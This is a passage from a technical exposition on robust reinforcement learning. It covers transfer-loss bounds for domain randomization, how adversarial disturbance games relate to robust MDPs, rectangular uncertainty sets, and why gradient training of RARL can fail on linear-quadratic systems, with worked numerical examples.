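Both reference policies keep a record of what has happened in the episode. In the corridor with two doors, each visit to a room takes two steps, so an episode of 1,000 steps allows 500 visits. A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin on every visit, and it loses about 250 points whichever door is good. A policy with memory loses half a point on average on the first visit and nothing afterwards.

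Without memory, the loss is proportional to episode length, however long the policy trains. Chen and colleagues conclude that their guarantee needs both randomization and memory. Without randomization, the policy never trains on some of the simulators that might match the real environment, and without memory, it can't identify which one does.

### Two ways for the guarantee to fail

Without the reachability condition, the loss can be proportional to $H$ even if the policy has memory. Suppose the agent starts in front of $M$ doors that lock behind it. One room gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, the others give none, and the rewarding room depends on the simulator. The agent can't tell which room it is before choosing, so it picks the right door with probability $1/M$. With 100 doors, it loses about 99 percent of the possible return on average.

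Chen and colleagues consider the condition natural for many robot tasks, since an arm can move from one position to another in a roughly constant time. But it fails when a mistake can't be undone, as when a fall ends the simulated hopper's episode or a walker steps off a cliff. The theorems give no bound for these tasks, which are the ones where engineers worry most about robustness.

The other failure involves large sets of simulators. Suppose there are 405 simulators and each episode has 100 steps. Action 1 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 2 gives less than 0.25 in 404 of the simulators and 1 in the last. Trying action 2 once loses more than 0.25 in each of the 404, over 101 in total, and gains at most 50 in the last, so the policy with the highest average reward across the simulators never tries it. If the last simulator is the real system, that policy gets a total reward of 50, while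 always choosing action 2 would get 100.

If rewards are deterministic, a policy that tries action 2 once, and continues only if the reward is 1, loses less than 0.5 on every simulator. So $C$ is at most 0.5, but $MC$ is about 202, more than the largest possible loss. The factor $M$ is therefore not just an artifact of the proof. Training for the worst-case return wouldn't help, because always taking action 1 guarantees a return of 50 in every simulator, and trying action 2 would lower that guarantee.

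Real parameters such as friction vary continuously, which makes the number of simulators infinite. Chen and colleagues handle this with a smoothness condition: near the real system, the trained policy's return may change by at most $L$ times the distance between two simulators. The bound on the loss is then, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{D\sqrt{dH}}{\nu_\epsilon}+L\epsilon,$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the family of simulators and $\nu_\epsilon$ is the probability of drawing a simulator within distance $\epsilon$ of the real one. The last simulator in the example above has no near neighbors, so the condition doesn't help there.

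Randomizing more parameters can make $\nu_\epsilon$ very small. Suppose a simulator counts as close when each parameter falls in an interval around its true value that covers a tenth of its range. Uniform draws satisfy this with probability 1 in 10 for one parameter, 1 in 1,000 for three, and 1 in $10^{95}$ for the 95 parameters that Peng and colleagues randomized. Most parameters probably have little effect on the return, so the number that matter may be much smaller. The theorem can't be used to find that number before training, because its smoothness condition applies to the trained policy.

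### What follows about the worst case

The bound $MC$ holds whichever simulator is real, so it is a worst-case guarantee on the *loss* over the set. It also limits how far domain randomization can fall short of the robust MDP's goal, the highest worst-case *return*. On each simulator, the best possible return is at least as high as that of any single policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ is at most $MC$ below it. Therefore

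$$\min_m R(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}},P_m)\ \ge\ \max_\pi\min_m R(\pi,P_m)-MC,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over policies with memory and the dynamics stay fixed during an episode. Averaging thus comes close to the robust solution when there are few simulators and the agent can identify them cheaply. When $MC$ approaches $H$, the inequality is empty, and the average-optimal policy may do very badly on a rare simulator.

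The guarantee covers only simulators on the list and only the expected return, so it doesn't rule out an occasional disastrous episode. It also doesn't cover safety limits, because the average cost over the simulators can underestimate the real cost. *SPiDR* therefore derives a pessimistic upper bound on the real cost, and a policy that keeps this bound below the limit is guaranteed to respect the limit in reality.

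### Testing the premises

The theorems assume that the real system is one of the simulated systems. This assumption is false if the robot's frame bends but the simulator models rigid bodies. The proof would then bound the loss on a simulated robot that resembles the real one, and a separate argument would have to relate that bound to the real robot. The assumption also excludes real systems whose dynamics change within an episode, as in gusty wind.

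Finding the best policy with memory is PSPACE-hard, a difficulty the oracle assumption sets aside. The problem remains hard for simpler policies. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) considers policies that choose actions from the current state and time step, and proves that deciding whether such a policy can reach a given average reward over a list of MDPs is NP-complete, even for three-step episodes. The hardness comes from having a long list, so the result does not show that the problem is hard with only two or three simulators.

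If training falls short of the oracle, the factor $M$ multiplies that shortfall too. If the trained policy's average return is $e$ below the best, its average loss is at most $C+e$ and its loss on the real system is at most $M(C+e)$. With 100 simulators, a shortfall of 1 in the average, which would be easy to miss, adds 100 to the bound.

Chen and colleagues also assume finitely many states and actions. There can be very many of each, since neither number enters the $\sqrt H$ bound, but a robot's motor commands are usually continuous. The voltage in Xu and Tran's cart, for example, can take any value between −10 and 10 volts. Xu and Tran state that all the bounds they know of require at least a finite set of actions, but they overlook bounds for linear systems with continuous actions.

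### Fitting the distribution to recorded data

The bound is $C/\nu$, so an engineer can lower it by giving the real system a higher probability. Fitting the distribution to data recorded from the robot can do this. Fickinger and colleagues proved that the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters under the conditions already described. Their basic theorem is that large errors become ever less likely as the data grow. If the logarithm of the fitted probabilities also changes smoothly with the distribution, a stronger version holds, in which the estimate eventually gets close to the truth and stays close with probability 1.

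They use this to define an *informative* method, one that eventually puts at least a fraction $\alpha$ of its probability near the real system. For a finite list, the derivation above gives a transfer loss of at most $C/\alpha$. With $C=2$ and $\alpha=0.5$, this bound is 4, compared with 200 for uniform randomization over 100 simulators. But the theorems give no rate, so an engineer can't tell how many recorded transitions are enough.

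The original proof requires every recorded transition to have at least some fixed probability under every candidate distribution, which rules out ordinary Gaussian noise. Fickinger and colleagues show that a weaker condition on very unlikely transitions is enough for the basic theorem.

The data must also be informative about the parameters. If the robot never slides in the recorded data, many friction values may fit equally well. The estimate then approaches the set of all distributions that explain the data, and the theorem doesn't establish which one the method picks or how large the set is. If no simulator matches the real system, the estimate approaches whichever distributions make the data most likely. This is sensible, but it gives no bound on the transfer loss.

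### Linear systems with quadratic costs

Control theorists often test ideas on the linear-quadratic regulator, which can be analyzed exactly. The next state is $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$, where $u_t$ is the control input and $w_t$ is random noise. States and inputs are continuous, and the controller minimizes the long-run average of a quadratic cost in $x_t$ and $u_t$. Domain randomization varies the entries of the matrices $A$ and $B$.

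*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to design a controller after estimating the system matrices $A$ and $B$ from $N$ experiments on the real system. The first treats the estimate as exact, the second minimizes the worst-case cost over a region of plausible values, and the third, domain randomization, minimizes the average cost over a uniform distribution on that region. The excess cost of all three controllers shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. For domain randomization and the controller that treats the estimate as exact, the bound matches the best rate any method can achieve, up to a constant. The bound for the worst-case controller is larger because it treats every parameter as if it were as damaging as the worst one. Fujinami and colleagues believe the difference is real but have not proved it.

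Minimizing the average cost is a stricter requirement here than in the earlier examples, because an unstable system has infinite cost. Suppose the true system is $x_{t+1}=1.05x_t+u_t+w_t$ and the estimate of the coefficient is 1.01. With a heavy penalty on control, the optimal controller for the estimate is $u_t=-0.0424x_t$. On the true system, the state then grows by about 0.8 percent per step, and the cost is infinite. If the engineer randomizes the coefficient uniformly between 0.96 and 1.06, any controller that fails to stabilize part of that range has an infinite average cost. The controller must therefore subtract more than $0.06x_t$, which stabilizes the true system too. A robot that earns zero after a fall faces only a finite penalty, so the policy with the best average reward can still fail on rare occasions.

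This suggests that randomization should help most when data are scarce, but the proof doesn't establish it. The theorem requires more experiments for randomization than for trusting the estimate, because Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out that the average-case controller does well over most of the region but has a very high cost near the true system. In 500 simulated repetitions on a system with three state variables, randomization stabilized the system with fewer experiments than trusting the estimate, and it later overtook worst-case control. The real system lay inside the model family throughout, and Fujinami and colleagues leave the case where it doesn't to future work.

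In the linear-quadratic case, proven algorithms can partly replace the oracle. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that gradient descent on a fixed sample of systems reaches the best average cost if the systems are sufficiently similar. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) analyzes an algorithm that lowers the average cost at every step without losing stability, though the proof that it converges quickly to the best controller needs an extra condition. In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) study the version closest to practice, which draws new systems at every update. They prove that, with high probability, it gets within any chosen error of the best average cost if it starts from a controller that stabilizes every system.

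The similarity condition in Nguyen-Le and Matni's theorem is extremely strict. The largest difference between two systems may not exceed $1/(50{,}000\,J^6)$, where $J$ is the best achievable cost, and a further factor can only lower this limit. Under their assumptions, $J$ is at least the number of state variables. A pole on a cart has four, so its limit is below 5 billionths. In their own experiment, they varied the pole's length from 0.2 to 0.8 meters, far outside the theorem's limit, and the method still worked. Redrawing eight systems at every update gave lower and more consistent costs than keeping the same eight, but took 22 percent more computing time. The proof explains little of that success. Its requirement that the systems be similar is also in tension with the first bound of Chen and colleagues, which is smallest when the simulators are easy to tell apart.

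All these results concern controllers without memory, and for some pairs of systems no linear controller of that kind stabilizes both. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example $x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t$, where $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1. The controller $u_t=kx_t$ stabilizes the first system only if $k$ is between −2.1 and −0.1, and the second only if $k$ is between 0.1 and 2.1. But $u_t=-0.21x_{t-1}$, which uses the previous state, stabilizes both. If the state starts at 1, its size over the next four steps is 1.1, 1.0, 0.87 and 0.75 in either system, and it keeps shrinking.

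The convergence proof extends to controllers that remember a fixed number of past states, and the algorithm lengthens the memory until the controller stabilizes all the systems. On ten simulated pendulums with different masses and lengths, the cost began to fall substantially only when the controller used five states. Longer memory lets one controller handle systems that differ more, but the proof requires the systems to be more similar as the memory gets longer. For three or more systems, no general procedure can determine how much memory is enough.

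For some pairs of systems, no linear controller can stabilize both, however much memory it has. One example is $x_{t+1}=x_t+bu_t+w_t$ with $b$ either 1.1 or −1.1, where the same input pushes the state in opposite directions. A nonlinear policy could apply one input, observe which way the state moved, and choose the sign of later inputs accordingly, but the convergence proofs don't cover such policies.

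## When the disturbance game solves the robust decision problem

The proofs for domain randomization bound how far an average-optimal policy can fall short on one simulator. Adversarial training has an exact result. If the adversary chooses a new disturbance at every step and the return is discounted, the policy that solves the game also solves a robust MDP, with the same worst-case return. The simulator and the disturbances available to the adversary determine that MDP's uncertainty set, which the engineer never writes down. The set may omit the real system or include dynamics far worse than any real system could have.

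### From disturbances to a set of dynamics

Let $D$ be the set of disturbances available to the adversary, such as all pushes on the hopper's foot up to some force. Let $P(s'\mid s,a,d)$ be the simulator's probability of next state $s'$ when the agent plays $a$ and the adversary plays $d$. For each state and action, the disturbances produce a set of possible next-state distributions:

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\{P(\cdot\mid s,a,d): d\in D\}.$$

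If the adversary may draw its disturbance at random, the set also contains every average of these distributions. For continuous states, *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) gives the probability of landing in a region as the total probability of the disturbances that lead there.

Each member of the uncertainty set specifies a next-state distribution for every state and action. When the adversary sees both the state and the action before it chooses, it can pick a distribution from $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ for each pair independently of its choices for other pairs. An uncertainty set that allows this is called *sa-rectangular* because, as in a rectangle, the value of one coordinate doesn't limit the others. In an *s-rectangular* set, choices are independent across states, but those for different actions in the same state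 may depend on each other.

A set is s-rectangular if, for any two members, using the first one's probabilities in some states and the second one's in the rest always gives another member of the set. A set of two simulators with friction coefficients of 0.4 and 0.8 fails this test. Mixing them can give a floor that is slippery when the robot's knee is bent and grippy when it is straight, which neither simulator describes.

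### The equivalence

Suppose that the following conditions hold:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and both players see the state.
- The adversary sees the agent's action before it chooses the disturbance.
- The set $D$ is compact (for forces, this means bounded and including its boundary), and the probabilities vary continuously with $d$, so a worst disturbance always exists.
- The disturbance affects the reward only through the next state.
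- The return is discounted, with $\gamma<1$.

Then the equation

$$v^*(s)=\max_a\min_{d\in D}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,d)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v^*(s')\right]$$

has exactly one solution. The number $v^*(s)$ is both the value of the game from state $s$ and the best worst-case return over the induced uncertainty set. A policy that takes the maximizing action in every state is optimal in both problems.

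The disturbances enter the equation only through the sets $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, so a game with pushes and a robust MDP with the same sets have the same equation. That equation has only one solution, because applying its right-hand side to two candidate solutions multiplies the distance between them by at most $\gamma$. The adversary can find the worst disturbance for each state and action separately. Because the uncertainty set is rectangular, these choices together form one member of it, $P^*$. These fixed dynamics lower the optimal policy's expected return as much as any adversary that changes its behavior over time could.

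Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 how to solve sa-rectangular robust MDPs efficiently in this way, as Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) recount in *Robust Markov Decision Process*. Grand-Clément writes that J. K. Satia and Roy Lave had already noted the link to games in 1973, in the first paper on robust MDPs, two decades after Lloyd Shapley introduced such games.

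Grand-Clément also proves a more general version. Suppose the adversary can choose a new member of a compact uncertainty set, rectangular or not, at every step after seeing the state and action. The value is the same as for the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains the original, called its rectangular extension. Playing against an adversary that changes the simulator's friction at every step therefore solves a robust MDP, but its uncertainty set includes the floor whose friction depends on the robot's knee.

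The equation still solves the game when the reward depends directly on the disturbance, as it does with a penalty on the adversary's force. But nature must then choose the rewards and the dynamics together, as in the PR-MDP.

Real robots have continuous states, for which the theorem needs further technical conditions. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) defines a continuous-state robust MDP directly from actions and disturbances, so it can be read as a game in the same way. The requirement that both players see the state is harder to relax. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) shows that when the agent observes the state only partially, the value can depend on when nature's choices become fixed and on who moves first.

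### Who moves first

When the adversary sees the action, the game is turn-based. Each time step splits into two half-steps. The agent first moves from state $s$ to an intermediate state $(s,a)$, and then the adversary chooses the disturbance that determines the next state. Each half-step is discounted by $\sqrt\gamma$, so a full step is discounted by $\gamma$. The agent gains nothing by randomizing, because the adversary sees the sampled action before responding, so one fixed action per state is enough.

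If the adversary sees only the state, the players in effect move at the same time. We can picture an example from Grand-Clément as a robot trying to get past a guard. Going left pays 1 and going right pays 2, but at each step the guard blocks one side. If the robot picks the blocked side, it earns nothing and tries again. The discount factor is 0.5. Let $x$ be the probability that the robot goes left. If the guard always blocks the left, the robot's return is $4(1-x)/(2-x)$, and if the guard always blocks the right, it is $2x/(1+x)$. The lower of the two is highest at $x=\sqrt3-1\approx0.73$, where both are about 0.85. A robot that always picks the same side earns 0 if the guard always blocks that side, and any robot earns 0 if the guard sees its choice before blocking.

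Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013 that a robust MDP with a convex, compact, s-rectangular uncertainty set has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, though the policy may have to be random. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. If the adversary can randomize its disturbance, the set at each state is convex.

Making the set convex adds fixed dynamics from which the agent can learn nothing useful. In the corridor with two doors, memory raised the return above 2.37 only because the good door never moved. The convex set also contains dynamics in which each door leads to the reward with probability one half on every visit. Although these dynamics never change, they too limit the agent to a return of 2.37. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) prove in *Beyond discounted returns* that for convex, compact, s-rectangular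 sets and discounted return, an adversary that remembers everything cannot lower the return further than one that fixes the dynamics at the start.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) worked out the remaining combinations in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The table lists the cases in which the game's equation also gives the correct value against dynamics that stay fixed. The set is at least s-rectangular in every row.

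| What the adversary sees | May the agent randomize? | Is the set convex? | Is the equation right for fixed dynamics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and action | Either | Either | Yes |
| State only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State only | Yes | No | Can fail if the agent has memory or a clock |
| State only | No | Either | Can fail if the agent has memory or a clock |

In the failing cases, the agent can learn about the adversary over several steps and use what it learned later, which the equation does not account for.

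Whether the adversary should see the action depends on what the disturbance represents. Wang and colleagues give the example of a shop that orders stock each day without knowing the demand. An adversary that sees the order can make demand low after every large order and high after every small one, which real customers would not do. Wind doesn't respond to a robot's motor commands either, so an adversary that represents wind should see only the state. *A dynamic game approach to distributionally robust safety specifications for stochastic systems* (2017) lets the disturbance player see the controller's current action, which makes that player more powerful.

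In RARL the two players act at the same time, so the corresponding uncertainty set is s-rectangular and the optimal policy may be random. How much the order of moves matters depends on the task. Over a short time step, the agent's and the adversary's forces have additive effects on the robot's acceleration. If the value also changes smoothly with the state, the effect on future return is roughly the sum of a term that depends on the agent's force and a term that depends on the adversary's, so neither player gains much by moving second. This approximation fails near contacts and falls, where a small difference in force can lead to a very different outcome.

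### Friction that is unknown but constant

The theorem requires disturbances that can differ from state to state, but a floor's friction coefficient is the same at every step. Suppose a robot can either run or walk in a two-step task without discounting. Running gives a reward of 10 in the first step only if friction is high, and 10 in the second step only if friction is low. Walking gives a total reward of 8 whatever the friction.

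| Friction | Running, step one | Running, step two | Running, total | Walking, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Low throughout | 0 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Low, then high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The robot should run, because running earns 10 on either floor. But an adversary that sets the friction at each step chooses low and then high, which reduces the return from running to 0, so the solution of the game is to walk. Walking earns 2 less than running whichever friction is real. The loss could be much larger, because walking would still be the game's solution if it earned only 0.1.

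In this example, domain randomization makes the right choice for any distribution over the two frictions, and so does an adversary that must set one friction for the whole episode, as in M2TD3. The step-by-step game makes the wrong choice because its uncertainty set is the rectangular extension of the two floors, which also contains the floor in the last row.

A guarantee against changing friction also covers constant friction, so the mistake is always on the cautious side. However, another policy may have a better guarantee when friction is constant.

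Making the adversary choose before it sees the state does not remove the problem. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, A and B, in which the agent has no choices and earns 1 whenever the state stays the same. The adversary picks the probability of moving to A, which must be the same from both states. If that probability never changes, the lowest return the adversary can force starting from A is about 4.99 with a discount factor of 0.9. If the adversary can change it at each step, it can alternate between sending the system to B and to A, which makes the return 0. It doesn't need to see the state to do this, because it knows where it last sent the system.

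Grand-Clément proves that no equation of this kind gives the right worst-case value for every reward, starting point and discount factor unless the convex hull of the uncertainty set is s-rectangular. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that without rectangularity, even approximating the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard.

Goyal and Grand-Clement partly avoid this problem by studying uncertainty sets in which every next-state distribution is a weighted average of a few unknown distributions, called factors. The weights are known, and nature picks each factor independently. A single factor can affect many states, which links their dynamics, but the best robust policy is still efficient to compute and can be deterministic. Unknown friction seldom has this form, because a change in friction does not usually act like a change in a few shared distributions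 with fixed weights. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes more generally that sets arising from shared hidden parameters often do not fit this model.

The step-by-step game also gives the agent no reason to find out what the friction is. Wang and colleagues construct a policy that learns the dynamics during the episode, against adversaries that fix one behavior for each state. They prove that this policy becomes nearly optimal as the discount factor approaches 1, when it has a long time to use what it has learned.

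Still, a step-by-step adversary can be the right model for a real system with hidden variables. If a motor loses 10 percent of its torque as it warms up, its torque depends on how hard it has worked. To an agent that can't measure the temperature, the dynamics seem to depend on the history. Wang and colleagues recommend a history-dependent adversary for such systems. If an engineer expects only a constant error, an adversary that sets its parameters once is a better model.

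### Forces in place of a wrong mass

The other question is whether the real error is among the disturbances at all. Consider an object that moves along a line, driven by a force $u$ between −10 and 10 newtons. The simulator gives it a mass of 1 kg, and its true mass is $m$. The true acceleration is $u/m$. In the simulator, with an added disturbance force $d$, it is $u+d$. The two are equal when

$$d=\left(\tfrac1m-1\right)u.$$

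| True mass (kg) | Equivalent force | Size at full control (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $u$ | 10 |
| 0.67 | $0.5u$ | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | $-0.33u$ | 3.3 |
| 2 | $-0.5u$ | 5 |
| 3 | $-0.67u$ | 6.7 |

An adversary with a limit of 5 newtons can imitate every mass from 2/3 to 2 kg, however the agent acts. It can imitate a mass of 3 kg only while the agent applies at most 7.5 newtons.

For any mass in the covered range, the game's value is a valid lower bound. Let $\sigma_m$ be the adversary strategy that always applies the force in the formula. Running a policy $\pi$ on the real object gives the same motion as running it in the simulator against $\sigma_m$. Since $\sigma_m$ is one of the strategies available to the adversary,

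$$R(\pi,m)=R(\pi,\sigma_m)\ \ge\ \min_\sigma R(\pi,\sigma).$$

The argument requires only that no adversary strategy produces a result below the calculated minimum, so the adversary doesn't have to behave like a mass during training.

The bound can be loose because most of the adversary's strategies don't correspond to any mass. An object at rest with no force on it stays at rest whatever its mass, but the adversary can push it with 5 newtons and bring it to 0.5 meters per second in a tenth of a second. The engineer can rule out these pushes by limiting the disturbance to half the agent's current force, $|d|\le|u|/2$. Every disturbance then corresponds to some mass between 2/3 and 2 kg.

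Even so, the mass can differ from one moment to the next. Suppose the agent accelerates at full force for one second and then brakes at full force. An object of constant mass stops after one more second, whatever its mass. The adversary can make the object behave like 2/3 kg while it speeds up and like 2 kg while it brakes. The object then reaches 15 meters per second and takes three seconds and 22.5 meters to stop, instead of one second and 7.5 meters. An agent trained in this game would approach the edge of a table much more slowly than any real mass in the range requires.

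The lower bound also requires the adversary to see the agent's action or be able to predict it from the state, because the force $\sigma_m$ depends on $u$. If the adversary sees only the state and the agent randomizes, the bound can fail. Suppose the task is to shake a part loose, which takes an acceleration of at least 8 meters per second squared in either direction. An agent that flips a coin between 10 and −10 newtons succeeds at least half the time against an adversary that can't see the coin, because a push of up to 5 newtons can reduce the acceleration below 8 in only one of the two directions. With a real mass of 2 kg, however, the acceleration is only 5 in either direction, so the agent never succeeds.

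An adversary that represents modelling errors should therefore see the agent's action, unlike one that represents wind. The problem doesn't arise with a deterministic agent, because the adversary can predict its action.

### Friction and delay

An adversary can use forces to imitate an error in the simulator's friction coefficient if it can push at the point of contact. Suppose a foot presses on the floor with 10 newtons, and the friction coefficient is 0.8 in the simulator but 0.4 in reality. The simulated floor resists sliding with up to 8 newtons and the real floor with up to 4, so the adversary has to push with 4 newtons in the direction the foot would slide. If the load triples on landing, the adversary needs 12 newtons. But if its limit is always 12 newtons, it can also push the foot in the air, where friction has no effect. An adversary that can push only on the torso generally cannot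 reproduce the change, because a force there acts on the joints differently.

Delay is a harder case. Suppose the real motors carry out each command one step late. This is equivalent to a disturbance of $d_t=u_{t-1}-u_t$, the previous command minus the current one, which can be as large as 20 newtons if commands range from −10 to 10. A disturbance limit of 5 newtons covers the delay only for a policy that never changes its command by more than 5 newtons between steps. A limit of 20 would cover every policy, but the adversary could then cancel any command and push with the motors' full force in the opposite direction, which would make most tasks impossible.

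The disturbance that imitates a delay depends on the previous command, so the adversary needs to remember that command. Under the theorem's conditions, an adversary with memory can do no more damage to a policy that uses only the current state than the worst adversary without memory. A guarantee computed against memoryless adversaries therefore also covers the delayed motors, as long as the force stays within the limit.

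### Averages over a long run

The theorem also holds for a fixed number of steps if the state includes the time remaining. This covers the game Pinto and colleagues define, although a policy network that receives only the robot's state, without the time remaining, may be unable to represent the solution. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* cites a lemma by Iyengar that, for a given policy in certain robust MDPs, fixed and changing dynamics give the same value with either a discounted return or a finite number of steps.

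The equivalence can fail when the objective is the average reward per step over an unlimited run. The Big Match, a game Dean Gillette introduced in 1957, is an example. At every step, the adversary secretly places a coin heads or tails up, and the agent either waits or commits.

- If the agent waits, it earns 1 for tails and 0 for heads, and the game goes on.
- If the agent commits, it earns 1 at this step and every later one if the coin shows heads, and nothing ever again if it shows tails.

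With a discounted return, the agent can guarantee half of the maximum by committing at each step with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which is about 9 percent for $\gamma=0.9$ and 1 percent for $\gamma=0.99$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this probability goes to zero, and an agent that never commits earns 0 against a coin that always shows heads. Under the average reward, any constant positive probability also fails, because the agent eventually commits and its average reward is then 0 against an adversary that always plays tails.

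An agent with a clock can do better if the adversary's behavior is fixed. At the first step it tosses its own coin to decide whether to commit immediately or wait forever. If the adversary plays heads with a constant probability $q$, the agent's average reward is $\tfrac12q+\tfrac12(1-q)=\tfrac12$. But if the adversary can also change its behavior over time, it can play tails at the first step and heads from then on, and the agent earns 0. In 1968 David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson proved that an agent that responds to the adversary's past choices can guarantee an average reward as close to one half as it likes, but no policy can guarantee exactly one half.

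Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the same difficulties arise for s-rectangular robust MDPs in general. With the average reward, an optimal policy may not exist, and if one does, it may have to change over time. If the adversary sees the action, an optimal policy exists and can be deterministic and memoryless, although the uncertainty set may have no single worst member. Training with a discount factor close to 1 to optimize the long-run average therefore has a stronger theoretical basis if the adversary sees the action.

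### Restricted policies and restricted adversaries

The theorem concerns the best of all possible policies against the worst of all possible adversaries, but training uses two neural networks of limited size. Write $V(\Pi,\Sigma)$ for the highest worst-case return when the agent must choose from a class $\Pi$ and the adversary from a class $\Sigma$. Restricting the agent cannot raise this value, and restricting the adversary cannot lower it. The value of a game between two networks may therefore be above or below the robust MDP's value.

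The robot and guard example shows both effects. With no restrictions, the value is about 0.85. If the robot must be deterministic, the value falls to 0, because the guard can predict its choice. If instead the guard can only block the right, the robot always goes left and the value rises to 1. That robot would earn nothing against an unrestricted guard, so its measured worst case of 1 is far higher than its real one.

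If the policy is deterministic, the adversary can work out the action from the state, so seeing the action gives it no new information. The best deterministic policy in the simultaneous game therefore has the same value as the solution of the turn-based game, where the adversary sees the action. Training a deterministic policy in effect solves the robust MDP for the larger, more pessimistic sa-rectangular set.

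Restrictions can also make the order of the maximum and the minimum matter. When the robot and the guard must both be deterministic and the guard commits first, the guard blocks the right and the robot earns 1. If the robot commits first under the same restriction, it earns 0. When both may randomize, the value is 0.85 in either order.

The theorem also relies on the agent being able to choose its action in each state independently of the others. A network uses the same weights for all states, so changing its action in one state usually changes it in others. A linear controller $u_t=kx_t$ is an extreme case, because the single number $k$ determines its action in every state. No single $k$ stabilizes both of the systems $x_{t+1}=\pm1.1x_t+u_t$, so nature can always make the controller fail if it picks the system after seeing $k$. If the controller sees the system before choosing $k$, it can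 always succeed.

The worst-case guarantee for a particular trained policy does not depend on these restrictions. If the policy is memoryless and held fixed, the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP with negated rewards, which standard algorithms can solve exactly when the number of states is manageable. The solution gives a lower bound on the policy's return for every member of the induced set, even if a better policy exists. For a simulated robot, an engineer can only train a new adversary against the frozen policy. The lowest return this adversary finds is an upper bound on the policy's true worst case, because a stronger adversary might find a lower one.

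## Whether training reaches the game's equilibrium

The equivalence with a robust MDP holds for the game's exact solution, which training doesn't compute. Training adjusts the weights of two neural networks in small steps, each of which helps one player against the other's current behavior. These steps can circle the equilibrium, stop somewhere else, or end with a robot that falls over in every episode.

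### Why gradient steps can miss the equilibrium

Circling happens even in a very simple game. Suppose the agent picks a number $x$ to maximize $xy$, and the adversary picks $y$ to minimize it. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both players move at the same time with step size $\eta$, the updates are

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y-\eta x,$$

and the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ at every step. With $\eta=0.1$, the players end up 64 percent farther away after 100 steps. If they take turns instead, they go around the equilibrium forever without approaching it.

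With neural networks, the return is neither concave in the agent's weights nor convex in the adversary's. Training can therefore settle at a point where no small change helps either player, although a large one would. For example, an adversary that has learned to push a robot from the left might do more damage from the right, but its network might have to pass through weaker pushes to get there, and gradient steps avoid those. The agent then learns to resist only pushes from the left.

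The players may also learn at different speeds. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that when a system is hard to stabilize, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller. One push can knock over a walking robot, which needs hundreds of adequate actions in a row to stay upright. An agent that falls almost immediately in every episode gets nearly the same return whatever it does, so it has little to learn from. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, plotted 50,000 states from adversarial training of a simulated walker. The states were widely scattered, and many had a low or tilted torso and almost no forward speed.

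### An exactly solvable case where training fails

*On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) studies RARL-style training on linear systems with quadratic costs. The agent minimizes a cost, and the adversary maximizes it but is penalized for the force it uses. Under standard assumptions, every point where both players' gradients are zero is an equilibrium, so training cannot get stuck at a point that isn't one, though it can still fail.

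Their example has a single state variable. The next state and the cost of each step are

$$x_{t+1}=2.7x_t-0.45u_t-0.15w_t,\qquad x_t^2+u_t^2-2.07\,w_t^2,$$

where $u_t=kx_t$ is the agent's input and $w_t=lx_t$ is the adversary's. The equilibrium is at $k\approx5.50$ and $l\approx-0.88$. Without an adversary, any $k$ between 3.78 and 8.22 stabilizes the system.

Suppose training starts at $k=4.6$ and $l=0$. Without a disturbance, this start is stable, and the state shrinks to 0.63 of its size at every step. But a constant disturbance $w$ holds the state at $0.15w/(1-0.63)\approx0.41w$. The agent's penalty is then about $3.64w^2$ per step, while the adversary's penalty for the disturbance is only $2.07w^2$. The adversary gains at every step for as long as it pushes, so it has no best response. Zhang and colleagues found that the adversary's updates drove the system into instability even with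 a step size of $10^{-10}$.

The starting policy therefore has to meet a stricter condition, called *robust stability*. The damage from any disturbance must be less than the penalty on that disturbance, which is the H-infinity condition on amplification. In this example, the condition holds for $k$ between about 4.95 and 6.66.

Training can fail even if the starting point meets the condition, when the players take turns updating and each goes too far. From $k=6.6$, the adversary's best response is $l\approx2.56$, which carries a penalty of $13.6x^2$ per step. If the adversary is then frozen, the agent's net cost per step is $(1+k^2-13.6)x^2$. This is negative when $k$ is below 3.55, so larger states lower the agent's total cost. Its updates lower $k$ toward 2.92, where the state stops shrinking and the total cost goes to minus infinity. With the adversary removed, a controller with $k=2.92$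 would let the state grow by 38 percent per step, because it depends on the adversary's push.

The remedy of Zhang and colleagues is a double loop:

1. Start from a robustly stabilizing policy.
2. Freeze the agent and train the adversary, starting from no disturbance, until it reaches its best response.
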